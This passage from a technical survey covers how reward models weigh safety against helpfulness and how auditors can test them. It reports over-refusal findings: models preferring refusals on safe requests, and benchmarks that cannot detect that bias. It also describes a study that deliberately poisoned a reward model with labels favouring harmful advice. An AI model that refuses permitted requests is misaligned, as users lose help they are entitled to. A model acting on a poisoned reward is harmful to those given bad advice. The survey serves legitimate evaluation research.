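Here λ is the weight on harmlessness, unrelated to the λ in the adversarial model. Raising it from 1 to 10 reduced helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% for the smallest model but only 1.5% for the largest.

A control experiment suggests that combining datasets does not in itself make reward models less accurate. Bai and colleagues added comparisons of text summaries to the helpfulness and harmlessness data, and large reward models trained on this mixture did as well on each part as models trained on that part alone. The difficulty of learning both helpfulness and harmlessness therefore seems to come from the two objectives, or from how people collected the labels, and not just from training one model on two tasks.

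Bai and colleagues suggest that the reward models may first recognise which kind of data a prompt belongs to and then score the responses accordingly. Larger models would then do better because they separate reasonable requests from harmful ones more accurately. If so, the result is less reassuring than it looks, because both tests contained only matched comparisons, where recognising the prompt type is enough. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's results at ρ = 1 show how badly such a model might do on mismatched comparisons. Nobody has repeated the mismatched test across the range of model sizes in the 2022 study, so it is unclear whether larger models would generalise better or just recognise prompt types more reliably.

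### Fifty-four small reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova used the same data in 2026 with open models and a wider range of tests. They trained six language models (three sizes each of GPT-2 and SmolLM2, up to 1.7 billion parameters) on helpfulness comparisons, on harmlessness comparisons and on both together. They used three random seeds for each combination, which produced 54 reward models. They updated all the parameters instead of using frozen embeddings. The combined training set included all the data from the other two, so a weaker result from combined training can't be due to missing data.

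The clearest results come from XSTest, the test that produced the lopsided harmlessness-only scores mentioned earlier. The version used here has 154 comparisons on dangerous requests, where refusing is the better response, and 250 on safe requests that contain alarming words, where answering is better.

| Training data | Accuracy where refusal is right | Accuracy where an answer is right | Average of the two |
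|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% | 52.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% | 51.4% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% | 75.0% |

A rule that always prefers a refusal would score 100% on the dangerous requests and 0% on the safe ones, for an average of 50%. The harmlessness-only models do barely better than this, and the helpfulness-only models do barely better than the opposite rule. Only the mixed models distinguish dangerous requests from safe ones to any useful extent. Tanwar and Atanasova emphasise that the mixed models often do worse than the better of the two single-objective models. That's true in each column of the table, but the single-objective models get their high scores by almost always preferring the same kind of response.

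The mixed models still make serious errors in both directions. On a separate set of 100 dangerous requests from RewardBench, they ranked the refusal first only 41.6% of the time. On XSTest, they preferred a refusal for 36% of the safe requests. An exchange rate that favoured safety more would reduce the first kind of error but increase the second. The models' main weakness is therefore that they don't distinguish dangerous requests from safe ones well enough.

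#### Behavioural retention

To measure how much is lost in joint training, Tanwar and Atanasova define *behavioural retention*. Take all the test comparisons that at least one of the two single-objective models ranks correctly. Retention is the share of these that the mixed model also ranks correctly:

retention = |M ∩ (H ∪ S)| / |H ∪ S|,

where H, S and M are the sets of comparisons that the helpfulness-only, harmlessness-only and mixed models get right. A value of 1 would mean that the mixed model keeps every correct ranking. The average was 0.57 on tests of helpfulness and 0.62 on tests of harmlessness. Retention was high on ordinary instructions, at 0.96 for one group, and on offensive requests, at 0.87. It was only about 0.24 on some comparisons designed so that the worse response looks attractive. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that joint training preserves broad habits but weakens finer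 judgements.

The measure does not support that conclusion very well. Suppose one model always prefers a refusal and another always prefers an answer. Neither has learned to judge anything, but one of them is right on every comparison between a refusal and an answer. H ∪ S then includes the whole test, and retention equals the mixed model's accuracy. The actual results are close to this case. On XSTest, retention was 0.86 where refusal was right and 0.68 where an answer was right, compared with accuracies of 86.1% and 63.9%. On the offensive requests, both figures were 87%. A low value therefore shows that the mixed model does badly on a test, as its accuracy already does, but not that it has lost an ability another model had.

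A second finding, which is easier to interpret, is that the mixed models' scores were closer to zero than those of the single-objective models, even when the mixed models ranked a comparison correctly. Bai and colleagues saw something similar in 2022, when their helpfulness-only models predicted very accurately how often people would agree with them, while their mixed models were slightly underconfident. The Bradley-Terry loss should produce smaller score differences when a model can't fully infer which objective a label reflects.

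#### The effect of size

These models are tiny by the standards of 2026, but even within their narrow range of sizes, the accuracy lost to joint training shrinks as the SmolLM2 models get larger. The mixed model's accuracy on held-out Anthropic data is about 6 points below the average of the two single-objective models at 135 million parameters, 4 points below at 360 million and 1 point below at 1.7 billion. This agrees with the trend Bai and colleagues found. The GPT-2 models do not follow it, as the largest is about 6 points behind, though its results varied much more between training runs.

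On XSTest, the accuracy of the mixed models rises from 69.7% with the smallest SmolLM2 model to 98.1% with the largest on dangerous requests, where refusal is right, but only from 66.1% to 68.1% on safe requests that sound dangerous, where an answer is right. This difference would be expected if the training data contain many cases of the first kind and few of the second. Three model sizes are too few to show whether the pattern continues, and Bai and colleagues warned, about a different result, that conclusions from small models may not hold for large ones.

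### Conflicting objectives and misleading shortcuts

Accuracy below chance could mean that the two objectives require opposite choices, or that the reward model has learned a shortcut that favors the wrong response on new prompts. The explanation seems to differ between the two directions of the test.

Tanwar and Atanasova's helpfulness-only models ranked the refusal first for only 0.2% of the dangerous requests in RewardBench. The real conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness is enough to explain this result, since the models were ranking replies more or less as the helpfulness labels had trained them to. A perfectly fitted helpfulness score should also fail this test.

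Conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness is a poor explanation for the opposite case, where models trained only on harmlessness data are tested on general instructions. Each comparison in the AlpacaEval part of RewardBench pairs a response from a strong model with one from a weaker model. There is little safety reason to prefer the weaker response, so a model that scores harmlessness should rank the better response first about 50% of the time. The harmlessness-only models did so in only 17.8% of the easy comparisons and 15.9% of the hard ones. They must have learned something from the red-teaming data, perhaps that short or evasive replies tend to win, and applied it to requests where it makes no sense.

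In four groups of comparisons designed to make the worse response look attractive, the harmlessness-only models were right 64% to 74% of the time, and the helpfulness-only models 21% to 41%. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust to deceptive responses, but the same shortcut could explain the result. A model that tends to prefer the less impressive response will do well on any test where the impressive one is wrong, and will do badly on AlpacaEval, as these models did.

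Results from Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest the same conclusion. Their harmlessness-only model ranked 49.5% of helpfulness comparisons correctly, which is chance level, whereas the results of Bai and colleagues were far below chance. Siththaranjan and colleagues had relabelled the data with GPT-3.5, so their harmlessness labels also covered ordinary prompts. A preference for evasive replies would not have reliably predicted those labels, so the model was less likely to learn it. The studies also differ in their models and in who produced the labels, so this comparison is only suggestive.

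### What the experiments can separate

A reward model can fail on tradeoffs because the necessary cases are rare or missing in its skewed data, or because it must give one score for conflicting objectives. Only the two experiments by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar vary the skew while holding the rest of the design nearly constant. In the UltraFeedback experiment, one rule produces all the labels, so labellers' preferences can't conflict. Skew alone reduced accuracy on conflicts by 6.7 points. In the Anthropic experiment, the multihead model gives each objective a separate score, so no score has to combine conflicting objectives. Tying the objective to prompt type reduced the model's accuracy on mismatched comparisons by 9.1 points, although the change of labeller may account for part of the drop.

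In the mixture experiments, adding harmlessness data gives a reward model both examples of new prompts and labels that may conflict with the helpfulness labels. The results show that a reward model trained on one objective can be badly wrong about the other, and that some data on each objective prevents the worst failures. Because the new prompts and the new labels are added together, the results do not show how much of the remaining error comes from conflict. Tanwar and Atanasova find internal evidence of interference, in neurons that matter for both objectives, but their training data are as skewed as the data in the other studies.

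Most of this evidence also depends on a single dataset from 2022, with responses from models far weaker than current ones. The dataset is still widely used. In October 2026, Tanwar and Atanasova counted more than 28,000 downloads a month and over 501 public reward models trained on it. The strict separation of objectives by prompt type comes from how Anthropic collected the data, so a dataset in which each labeller weighs safety and helpfulness together should not have that particular problem. The UltraFeedback experiment is the only one here that shows the effect of correlated qualities in another dataset, and it doesn't involve safety.

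Other pairs of objectives may behave differently too. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) trained a policy to follow whatever weights a user puts on two objectives, such as 80% harmlessness and 20% helpfulness. For harmlessness and helpfulness, training mostly on balanced weights was enough. For humour and helpfulness, the same approach gave poor results, and the policy needed more training on weights near the extremes. The experiment tested policies, not reward models, but results for reward models may also depend on the pair of objectives.

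None of these studies asked people to weigh safety and helpfulness together on real tradeoff pairs, so none measures whether a reward model learned to weigh them as people want. An experiment could measure this by having the same people label every comparison for overall quality. Researchers would train reward models on sets of 30,000 comparisons, varying the share of tradeoff pairs from half to almost none, and test each model on new tradeoff pairs. If accuracy fell as the share fell, the skew in the data would be responsible, because the labellers and their instructions would be the same throughout. A second series could keep the number of tradeoff pairs fixed and add more dominance pairs, to show whether the share matters or only the number. If accuracy were low even when tradeoff pairs made up half the data, the likely causes would be disagreement among the labellers or a reward model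 that cannot detect the relevant features.

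## Testing a reward model on separate groups of comparisons

An auditor given a finished reward model usually can't retrain it on different data, but can still measure how it ranks responses when safety and helpfulness conflict. To do this, the auditor has to separate the test comparisons by kind and report a result for each kind.

### Sorting the test comparisons

People or an AI model first rate every response in the test set for safety and for helpfulness, as in the count before training. The auditor uses these ratings to sort the comparisons into dominance pairs and tradeoff pairs, and splits the tradeoff pairs by which response should win. For example, an explanation should win when someone asks how to sharpen a kitchen knife, even though a refusal is perhaps very slightly safer, but a refusal should win when someone asks how to hide a sedative in a flatmate's drink.

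Without this split, a reward model that always preferred the safer response would score 80% on the tradeoff pairs if the safer response should win 80% of them. Comparing a model's accuracy on the two halves also helps to identify the fault.

| Safer response should win | More helpful response should win | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| High accuracy | Low accuracy | Too much weight on safety |
| Low accuracy | High accuracy | Too little weight on safety |
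| Low accuracy | Low accuracy | The reward model can't tell the two kinds of request apart, or the test labels are poor |

A single preference label per pair is not enough to sort the comparisons into groups. In the two-weight example, labellers choose the safer response in 73% of the (1, −2) pairs. An auditor who sorted these pairs by one label each would put 27% of them in the group where the more helpful response should win. A reward model with the right weights would then be marked wrong on every one of those pairs.

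### Accuracy, calibration and the worst group

Accuracy within each group is the first thing to measure, but it doesn't measure how confident the reward model is. *Calibration* is how closely predicted probabilities match labellers' choices. Among comparisons where the reward model gives one response an 80% chance of being chosen, labellers should choose that response about 80% of the time.

Calibration can look good overall but be very poor on tradeoffs. This can happen when the reward model that learned weights of (2, 2) instead of (3, 1) is tested on 95% dominance pairs and 5% tradeoff pairs.

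| Group | Average confidence in the higher-scoring response | Share of labels that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance pairs | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Tradeoff pairs | 88.1% | 26.9% |
| All comparisons | 97.7% | 94.6% |

The overall gap is 3 points, which many developers would accept, but the gap on tradeoff pairs is 61 points. For these pairs, it helps to report the predicted and actual chances that the *safer* response wins, here 12% and 73%, because they also show the direction of the error. Developers who rescale scores before checking calibration should use one scaling factor for the whole test set, since a separate factor for each group could hide the problem.

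The auditor should also report the lowest accuracy of any group, so that high accuracy in other groups doesn't hide it. This figure is biased downwards when there are many small groups. If a reward model has a true accuracy of 80% in each of ten groups, and each group has 50 comparisons, the worst group will score about 71% on average by chance alone. The auditor should therefore report a margin of error for every group and retest any surprisingly bad group on new comparisons.

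### How many tradeoff pairs the test needs

For a margin of error m at 95% confidence, the number of comparisons in a group should be at least

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²,

where p is the true accuracy. The auditor doesn't know p in advance, so the safe choice is p = 0.5, which gives the largest n. For a margin of 5 points, n = 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025 = 384.2, or 385 tradeoff pairs. If 5% of comparisons are tradeoffs, a random sample needs about 7,700 comparisons to contain that many.

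| Margin of error | Tradeoff pairs | Random comparisons if 5% are tradeoffs | Random comparisons if 1% are tradeoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 97 | 1,940 | 9,700 |
| 5 points | 385 | 7,700 | 38,500 |
| 3 points | 1,068 | 21,360 | 106,800 |

These figures are for all tradeoff pairs together. To get a 5-point margin of error for each kind of tradeoff, the auditor needs 385 pairs where the safer response should win and 385 where the more helpful one should. If the more helpful response should win only a fifth of the tradeoffs, a random sample would need about 38,500 comparisons to include 385 of those pairs, even when 5% of comparisons are tradeoffs.

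An ordinary held-out set is far smaller than this. In the earlier example with 1,000 held-out comparisons, the reward model got 15 of the 50 tradeoff pairs right, or 30%, with a margin of error of 13 points either way. The auditor could conclude that the reward model does worse than chance on tradeoffs, but could not tell whether a repaired version with 40% accuracy was better.

The auditor can instead look for tradeoff pairs on purpose. One way is to write or collect prompts like the locked-out tenant's and obtain a refusal, a partial answer and a full answer to each. Another is to have an AI rater screen existing comparisons. Suppose it flags 90% of the true tradeoffs and wrongly flags 5% of the dominance pairs. If 500 of 10,000 random comparisons are tradeoffs, it would flag 450 tradeoffs and 475 dominance pairs, so people would need to read only about 790 flagged comparisons to find 385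 tradeoffs. The AI rater may miss the subtlest tradeoffs, so people should also read a random sample of the comparisons it did not flag. The auditor should not use the reward model under test to choose comparisons, because selecting those that are difficult for it would automatically lower its measured accuracy.

Deliberate sampling changes the mix of comparisons, but the auditor can still calculate overall accuracy by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of ordinary comparisons.

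Comparisons that share a prompt aren't fully independent evidence. If a reward model's successes on comparisons from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, using three comparisons per prompt multiplies the variance by 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6. The auditor would then need 616 comparisons instead of 385 for the same precision.

Testing two reward models on the same comparisons makes it easier to tell which is better than testing them on separate sets. Suppose exactly one of the two models is right on 20% of 385 shared comparisons, and one model leads by 5 percentage points. The margin of error on that lead is 4.4 points. With separate sets of 385 comparisons each, it could be as large as 7.1 points.

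### Deciding which response should win

The right answer can come from a written policy, several people's judgements, or a group that discusses the case before deciding. A policy suits an auditor who wants to know whether the reward model follows the developer's rules. The policy has to be more specific than "be safe and helpful". For example, it might allow general explanations of how locks work but not instructions for a particular brand of lock.

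Detailed criteria can greatly affect an AI judge's accuracy. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small language models as judges on the safety part of RewardBench, a public test of reward models. Adding a written rubric raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter judge from 84.2% to 95.3%, while letting it reason first raised accuracy to 87.7%. With a rubric, a 1.7-billion-parameter judge improved from 71.6% to 84.5%, but a 0.6-billion-parameter judge fell from 47.8% to 44.0%. The researchers wrote a separate rubric for each subset of RewardBench, and within each safety subset the correct choice is always the same kind of response. Some of the improvement may therefore come from rubrics that revealed which kind to choose.

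A filtering rule can also decide tradeoffs between safety and helpfulness before anyone examines them. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe how they built the chat version of Meta's language model of the same name. They left out every comparison where labellers had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because they believed that safer responses would also be the ones people prefer. A test set built this way contains no case where a response marked unsafe is preferred to one marked safe, so it can't show whether the guidelines mark too many harmless answers as unsafe.

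Where no policy settles which response is better, several people can label each comparison. In the two-weight example, a reward model with the true weights matches 73% of single labels on tradeoff pairs. It matches the majority of three labellers 82% of the time and the majority of five 88%. Extra labels raise the accuracy a good reward model can reach, which makes a bad one easier to spot.

Discussion is slower but useful when labellers have missed something, such as a fact about how dangerous a drug is. It won't remove a real difference in values. Labellers should record their own judgements first, then read each other's reasons and judge again, so that the auditor can see how much the discussion changed their minds.

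When people still disagree, the auditor shouldn't force an answer. One reasonable approach is to ask five labellers and treat a comparison as settled if at least four agree. The auditor then reports accuracy on the settled comparisons. For the contested ones, the auditor reports the gap between the reward model's predicted probability for each response and the share of labellers who chose it. If three of five labellers prefer a refusal, a predicted probability of 60% for the refusal matches their split, while 99% is far too confident.

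*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that reward models match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly, so an auditor with enough labellers should also check whether the results depend on which group's labels count as correct.

Public tests have disputed labels too. In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) asked three people to judge samples of comparisons from RewardBench and from their own test. People agreed with the labels on 89.1% of the harmlessness comparisons from RewardBench, but on 78.0% of those from RMB, where the differences are subtler. A reward model that scores 95% on RewardBench's safety comparisons therefore agrees with the labels more often than these people did. Zhou and colleagues also weighted comparisons by how consistently two large language models voted on them, but this did not help the test predict how well a reward model selects responses.

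### Llama 2's accuracy by strength of preference

The Llama 2 paper is an early example of reporting reward model accuracy by group. Touvron and colleagues trained one reward model mainly for safety and another mainly for helpfulness. They grouped comparisons by how strongly labellers said they preferred one response, and reported accuracy for each group.

| Reward model and test set | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
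|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety model, safety test | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Helpfulness model, safety test | 89.9% | 73.2% | 63.8% | 54.5% | 62.8% |
| Safety model, helpfulness test | 64.6% | 57.5% | 53.8% | 52.2% | 56.2% |
| Helpfulness model, helpfulness test | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |

The safety model averages 64.5%, but its accuracy ranges from near-perfect in some groups to barely above chance in others. Touvron and colleagues attribute the decline to subjective judgements and fine details, and think that accuracy on the clearest cases matters most for improving the chat model. That may be right for average quality, but a close tradeoff would probably fall in one of the groups where the model is less accurate.

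But strength of preference, like the measures of difficulty used to filter training data, can't be used to distinguish a tradeoff from a subtle difference in quality. Only 18% of the safety comparisons had a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one. Both responses were safe in 47% and unsafe in 35%. The table therefore shows how accuracy falls as choices become harder, but not how either reward model handles tradeoffs.

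### RewardBench and its successors

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first widely used public test of reward models. It has 2,985 comparisons, including 740 on safety that each pair a refusal with an answer. The refusal should win in the 490 safety comparisons with dangerous or offensive requests, and the answer should win in the other 250, which use safe requests from XSTest. A reward model that always scored the refusal higher would get 66% of the safety comparisons right.

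On XSTest, Lambert and colleagues found the same kind of split in larger models that Tanwar and Atanasova later found in small ones.

| Model | Safety score | XSTest, refusal should win | XSTest, answer should win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 DPO 70B | 83.9% | 85.7% | 90.4% |
| StableLM 2 12B Chat | 82.6% | 91.6% | 56.8% |
| Qwen1.5 14B Chat | 76.3% | 80.5% | 41.6% |
| UltraRM 13B | 54.3% | 66.2% | 94.8% |

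StableLM and Tulu have nearly the same safety score, but StableLM wrongly prefers the refusal for 43% of the safe requests and Tulu for only 10%. With 250 comparisons in that subset, the margin of error is at most about 6 points, so chance does not explain the difference.

Few of these comparisons are difficult tradeoffs. Most of the comparisons on safe requests are dominance pairs. When a request is plainly dangerous, the answer is more helpful to the person who asked, but hardly anyone would choose it. RewardBench is therefore a good test of whether a reward model can distinguish safe requests from dangerous ones, but not of the model's exchange rate between helpfulness and safety. It is also nearly saturated, since the highest score among 24 models in a 2026 comparison was 95.0%.

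*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,865 prompts, mostly unpublished questions from real users. The reward model has to score one correct response above three wrong ones, so random guessing gets 25%. The final score is the average over six areas, including safety.

Each of the 450 safety items has one correct response, which declines the request at least in part, and three incorrect responses that comply. A reward model that always preferred refusals would score 100% on safety, so this part of the test can't detect a bias towards over-refusal. In one example, a user wants a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, and the correct response is a refusal that mentions the risk of infection. Some people would weigh this tradeoff differently and prefer an answer with careful advice on hygiene, but the test counts that preference as an error.

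The open reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B led Malik and colleagues' table with 84.1% overall and 96.7% on safety. It was still in use as a state-of-the-art model in October 2026, when Puri and Prakash, in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, deliberately damaged it by training it on 1,000 comparisons, all from medicine or all from finance, in which the label favoured harmful advice over sound advice. They then tested it on similar comparisons from seven other fields.

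| Version | Prefers harmful advice, other fields | RewardBench 2, overall | RewardBench 2, safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 83.8% | 96.3% |
| Trained on harmful medical advice | 86.0% | 78.5% | 85.3% |
| Trained on harmful financial advice | 97.3% | 79.0% | 89.8% |

Both damaged versions still scored higher overall than an unmodified sister model based on Qwen3, which got 77.9%. Their safety scores fell further, but 85% or 90% would not alarm someone who had not seen the original's score. A likely reason the safety scores stayed this high is that the safety items compare refusing a dangerous request with answering it, whereas Puri and Prakash compare two answers to an ordinary request, one of them harmful. An auditor needs a separate group for comparisons like Puri and Prakash's, even though they are dominance pairs.

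RM-Bench, from 2024, varies the length and style of responses, and according to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), it also tests sensitivity to subtle changes in content. It uses RewardBench's prompts, so its safety prompts have the same shortage of borderline requests. It is mainly useful for detecting reliance on style. Malik and colleagues tested 17 reward models on both RewardBench and RM-Bench and found a correlation of 0.98 between the scores. However, three of the models were weak controls trained on reversed labels. Without those three, the correlation in the published scores is 0.69, so the two tests are less interchangeable than the 0.98 correlation suggests.

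High scores also don't guarantee a good policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse policy performance after training.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness in RMB

RMB has more than 18,000 comparisons, built from 2,134 prompts from people seeking help and 1,021 red-teaming prompts. GPT-4 rated responses to the help-seeking prompts for helpfulness and responses to the red-teaming prompts for harmlessness. In some harmlessness comparisons, both responses are harmless but one is better. For instance, a compassionate reply to a user who mentions self-harm is better than a flat refusal.

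This makes the harmlessness comparisons more varied than RewardBench's, but the labels still don't reflect the tradeoff between safety and helpfulness. Some pairs may involve that tradeoff, but the test can't identify them because nobody rated the responses to red-teaming prompts for helpfulness. The comparisons are also separated by prompt type, which caused problems in Anthropic's data.

Zhou and colleagues ranked the ten best models on the helpfulness and harmlessness halves of the test and found a correlation of −0.57 between the two rankings. Models that were strong on helpfulness tended to be weaker on harmlessness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, came first on helpfulness but much lower on harmlessness. The researchers conclude that it is hard for a reward model to be good at both.

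The published scores support a weaker conclusion. Across all 19 models on the leaderboard, accuracy on helpfulness pairs and accuracy on harmlessness pairs have a rank correlation of +0.69, so models that do better on one tend to do better on the other. Choosing the ten models with the highest combined scores can itself create a negative correlation, because a model that is weak on one type of pair has to be strong on the other to make the list. Even among those ten, the correlation is close to zero for ordinary pairs and strongly negative only for the harder items, where one response has to beat several others. Some language models used as judges also gave neutral verdicts on harmful material because of their safety training, which would lower their harmlessness scores regardless of what they had learned about harm.

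The highest overall score was 73.8%, from GPT-4o in 2024. Starling-RM-34B was the best dedicated reward model at 71.2%.

### Changing the request and keeping the responses

Lambert and colleagues describe a test presented in 2024 at ICLR, a machine learning conference, as a benchmark of contrasting instructions. It pairs two similar instructions that need different answers, and a consistent reward model should score each answer higher under its own instruction. The comparisons test whether a response fits the instruction, so they don't cover safety tradeoffs.

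An auditor could use the same design for safety. In one request, the user might ask how to open their own locked suitcase, and in the other, how to open someone else's suitcase taken from an airport carousel. The two candidate responses, a refusal and an explanation, stay the same, but the correct choice changes. The reward model gets credit only if it ranks the responses correctly in both comparisons. A model that always prefers refusals would score 50% on the individual comparisons but zero on the sets of two.

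The opposite check is to reword a request without changing its meaning and see whether the ranking stays the same. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, did this for language models with about 10,000 harmless prompts. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused 4.7% of them, but 41% of Mistral's refusals counted as severely inconsistent with its treatment of similar prompts, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. The measure depends partly on each model's internal representations and on a cut-off, so the difference may be exaggerated. Even so, models with the same refusal rate can behave quite differently, and the same may be true of reward models with the same overall score.

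### Opposite biases that cancel out

In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, first posted in May 2026 as *Misaligned by Reward*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 models on social questions. Their safety test has 1,183 comparisons between a safe and an unsafe response. The five leading reward models they studied in most detail ranked 84.0% to 92.2% of these comparisons correctly. Most of the five were weakest on discrimination, where two scored only 76.4%. The labels cover only safety, so the test does not separate tradeoffs from dominance pairs, where the safe response is also at least as helpful.

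Their results on stereotypes show how an average can hide errors in both directions. The researchers gave each reward model a short context with two continuations, one stereotypical and one anti-stereotypical. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 chose the anti-stereotypical continuation 49% of the time, which looks neutral. By category, it did so 36% of the time for gender, 42% for profession, 57% for race and 60% for religion. A reward model could look balanced in the same way if it leaned too far towards safety on medical questions and too far towards helpfulness on questions about weapons. An auditor should therefore also break down the tradeoff results by topic.

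Another of their tests does contain a tradeoff, although not the usual one. The reward model has to choose between a stereotypical sentence that fits the context and an irrelevant sentence. Four of the five models chose the relevant sentence 87% to 95% of the time. InternLM2-7B-Reward, which avoided stereotypes most strongly, chose the irrelevant one 56% of the time. It would have looked like the best of the five if they had tested only for stereotypes.

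But that result depended heavily on the format. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an explicit instruction to continue the text, InternLM2 chose the irrelevant sentence only about 13% of the time. On a set of everyday moral judgements, the accuracy of another reward model, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, rose from 39.4% to 99.6% when the prompt made clear what kind of response to prefer. If a reward model's accuracy on a group of comparisons is below chance, an auditor should therefore repeat the test with the request worded as a real user would put it before concluding that the model has learned the wrong tradeoff between safety and helpfulness.

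## Testing which features a reward model responds to

A reward model can also rank tradeoff pairs correctly for the wrong reason. When someone asks how to hide a sedative in a flatmate's drink, the refusal may score higher because the request is dangerous, or because refusals usually open with an apology and responses with apologies were preferred in most training comparisons. If the model is rewarding the apology, it may also give a high score when the policy produces a response that apologises and then explains how to hide the sedative.

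An auditor can tell these cases apart by analysing the scores, editing the responses, retraining the model to predict a range of scores, or examining its internals. These methods are listed roughly in order of increasing effort.

### Regressing scores on labelled features

The simplest test needs only the reward model's scores and a list of features for each response. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) ran it on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They used GPT-4 Turbo to label both responses in all 160,800 comparisons on 19 features, such as whether the last reply was helpful, harmless, eloquent or a refusal. They then scored the responses with two small reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. One had been trained on three datasets about the quality of answers and summaries, and the other on those three plus the Anthropic data.

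They modelled the scores as

r(x, y) = α + Σ βₖ fₖ(y) + error,

where fₖ(y) is 1 if response y has feature k and 0 if not, and α is a constant for each comparison. Subtracting one response's equation from the other's removes α. The weight βₖ, which Revel and colleagues call the *feature imprint*, therefore depends only on how two responses to the same prompt differ.

| Feature | Reward model without Anthropic data | Reward model with Anthropic data |
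|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Helpful | 0.79 | 1.08 |
| Eloquent | 1.40 | 0.81 |
| Refusal | −0.12 | 0.61 |
| Coherent | 0.23 | −0.38 |

For the model trained on the Anthropic data, the exchange rate is 2.09/1.08 = 1.94, and the published standard errors imply a narrow margin of about ±0.04. But because the features are mostly yes-or-no labels, the rate shows only that a harmless, unhelpful response outscores a harmful, helpful one when all other features are equal. An auditor needs graded ratings to measure how much lost helpfulness a small gain in safety offsets in the model's score.

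Other features also affect the choice between a refusal and an answer. Replacing a harmful, helpful answer with a harmless, unhelpful refusal raises the predicted score by 2.09 − 1.08 + 0.61 = 1.62 points. The refusal feature itself contributes 0.61 points, more than a third of the total, and an auditor who looked only at the exchange rate would miss that contribution.

Some of the weights are odd. The reward model trained without the Anthropic data appears to reward harm, although nobody trained it to. This is probably because harmful responses differed from harmless ones in ways GPT-4 Turbo did not label, such as directness. The negative weight on coherence probably reflects its overlap with helpfulness, since holding helpfulness fixed means comparing coherent responses with incoherent ones that GPT-4 Turbo still labeled helpful. Revel and colleagues dropped a feature only if the others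 predicted more than 80% of its variation, so two features with a correlation of 0.89 could both stay in.

Labelling errors can also distort the ratio. Revel and colleagues relabelled 1% of the data with two smaller models, which largely agreed with GPT-4 Turbo on harmlessness, agreed less on helpfulness, and sometimes did not agree at all on eloquence. Random errors in a feature usually shrink its estimated weight towards zero. For example, if errors had shrunk the helpfulness weight by 30% and the harmlessness weight by 10%, the true ratio would be 1.5 instead of 1.94.

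The regression is also limited by the shortage of tradeoffs in its data. In 73% of comparisons, GPT-4 Turbo gave both responses the same labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. It judged 5.8% of preferred responses and 10.5% of rejected ones harmful, so at most 16.3% of comparisons can differ in harmlessness, and the tradeoffs are among those. However, an auditor can easily fix this shortage by writing new responses and scoring them with the reward model. These scores also lack the randomness of the human choices that the developer fitted the model to.

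#### The 26% figure

Revel and colleagues also report *alignment resistance*, the share of comparisons in which the reward model scores the rejected response higher. This happens in 26% of the 160,800 comparisons the model was trained on. The paper's breakdown shows that this figure covers the whole dataset, although the abstract applies it to the parts where the AI labeller disagreed with people. For the model trained without the Anthropic data, the share is about 43%. Both models misrank the same 18% of comparisons, and only the model trained with the Anthropic data misranks another 8%.

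Alignment resistance is therefore the error rate on the training set. An accuracy of 74% is unremarkable for these data, given how often researchers and crowdworkers disagreed on them. Revel and colleagues also find signs that the labels are noisy. Among comparisons where GPT-4 Turbo favoured one response, its choice matched the human label in 86% of those that both reward models ranked correctly, but in only 34% of those that both got wrong.

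That agreement isn't useful for judging tradeoffs, because the researchers' rule for turning GPT-4 Turbo's labels into a choice always ranks a helpful, harmful response above a harmless, unhelpful one. Whenever a crowdworker chose a safe refusal over a dangerous answer, the rule counted GPT-4 Turbo as disagreeing.

### Editing one property at a time

A regression can attribute the effect of an apology to safety if nobody labelled apologies. Editing a response to change one property and leave the rest alone avoids this. It needs no training data, but someone has to check that the edit changed only the intended property.

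Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, define two measures for such edits. Let y′ be an edited version of the preferred response y⁺. The *margin* is the score gap between the two responses in a comparison:

original margin m = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

edited margin m′ = r(x, y′) − r(x, y⁻).

The margin change is |m − m′|, and a preference flip occurs if m′ is below zero. The rejected response's score cancels out of the margin change, so the margin change equals the absolute change in the edited response's score.

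An auditor should keep the sign of the margin change, because the absolute value doesn't show whether removing bullet points raised or lowered the score. The flip measure also counts comparisons that the reward model misranked before the edit, so to isolate the edit's effect, the auditor should count only comparisons where m was positive and m′ is negative. Some reward models spread their scores more widely than others, so the auditor should divide margin changes by each model's typical margin before comparing models.

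Liu and colleagues edit responses by fixed rules. For ordinary conversation and safety examples, the rules strip formatting, cut redundant text, replace confident or flattering phrases, and delete repetition. An edited response must keep at least 55% of the original's words, or 75% for code and 85% for maths, where it must also keep every number. These checks are too weak for a safety audit. Cutting "do not" from "do not mix bleach with ammonia" reverses the warning but keeps four of the six words, which is enough to pass the 55% check. The rules would not make that cut, but a rule that removes redundant sentences could well remove a repeated warning. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their edits may sometimes alter useful content.

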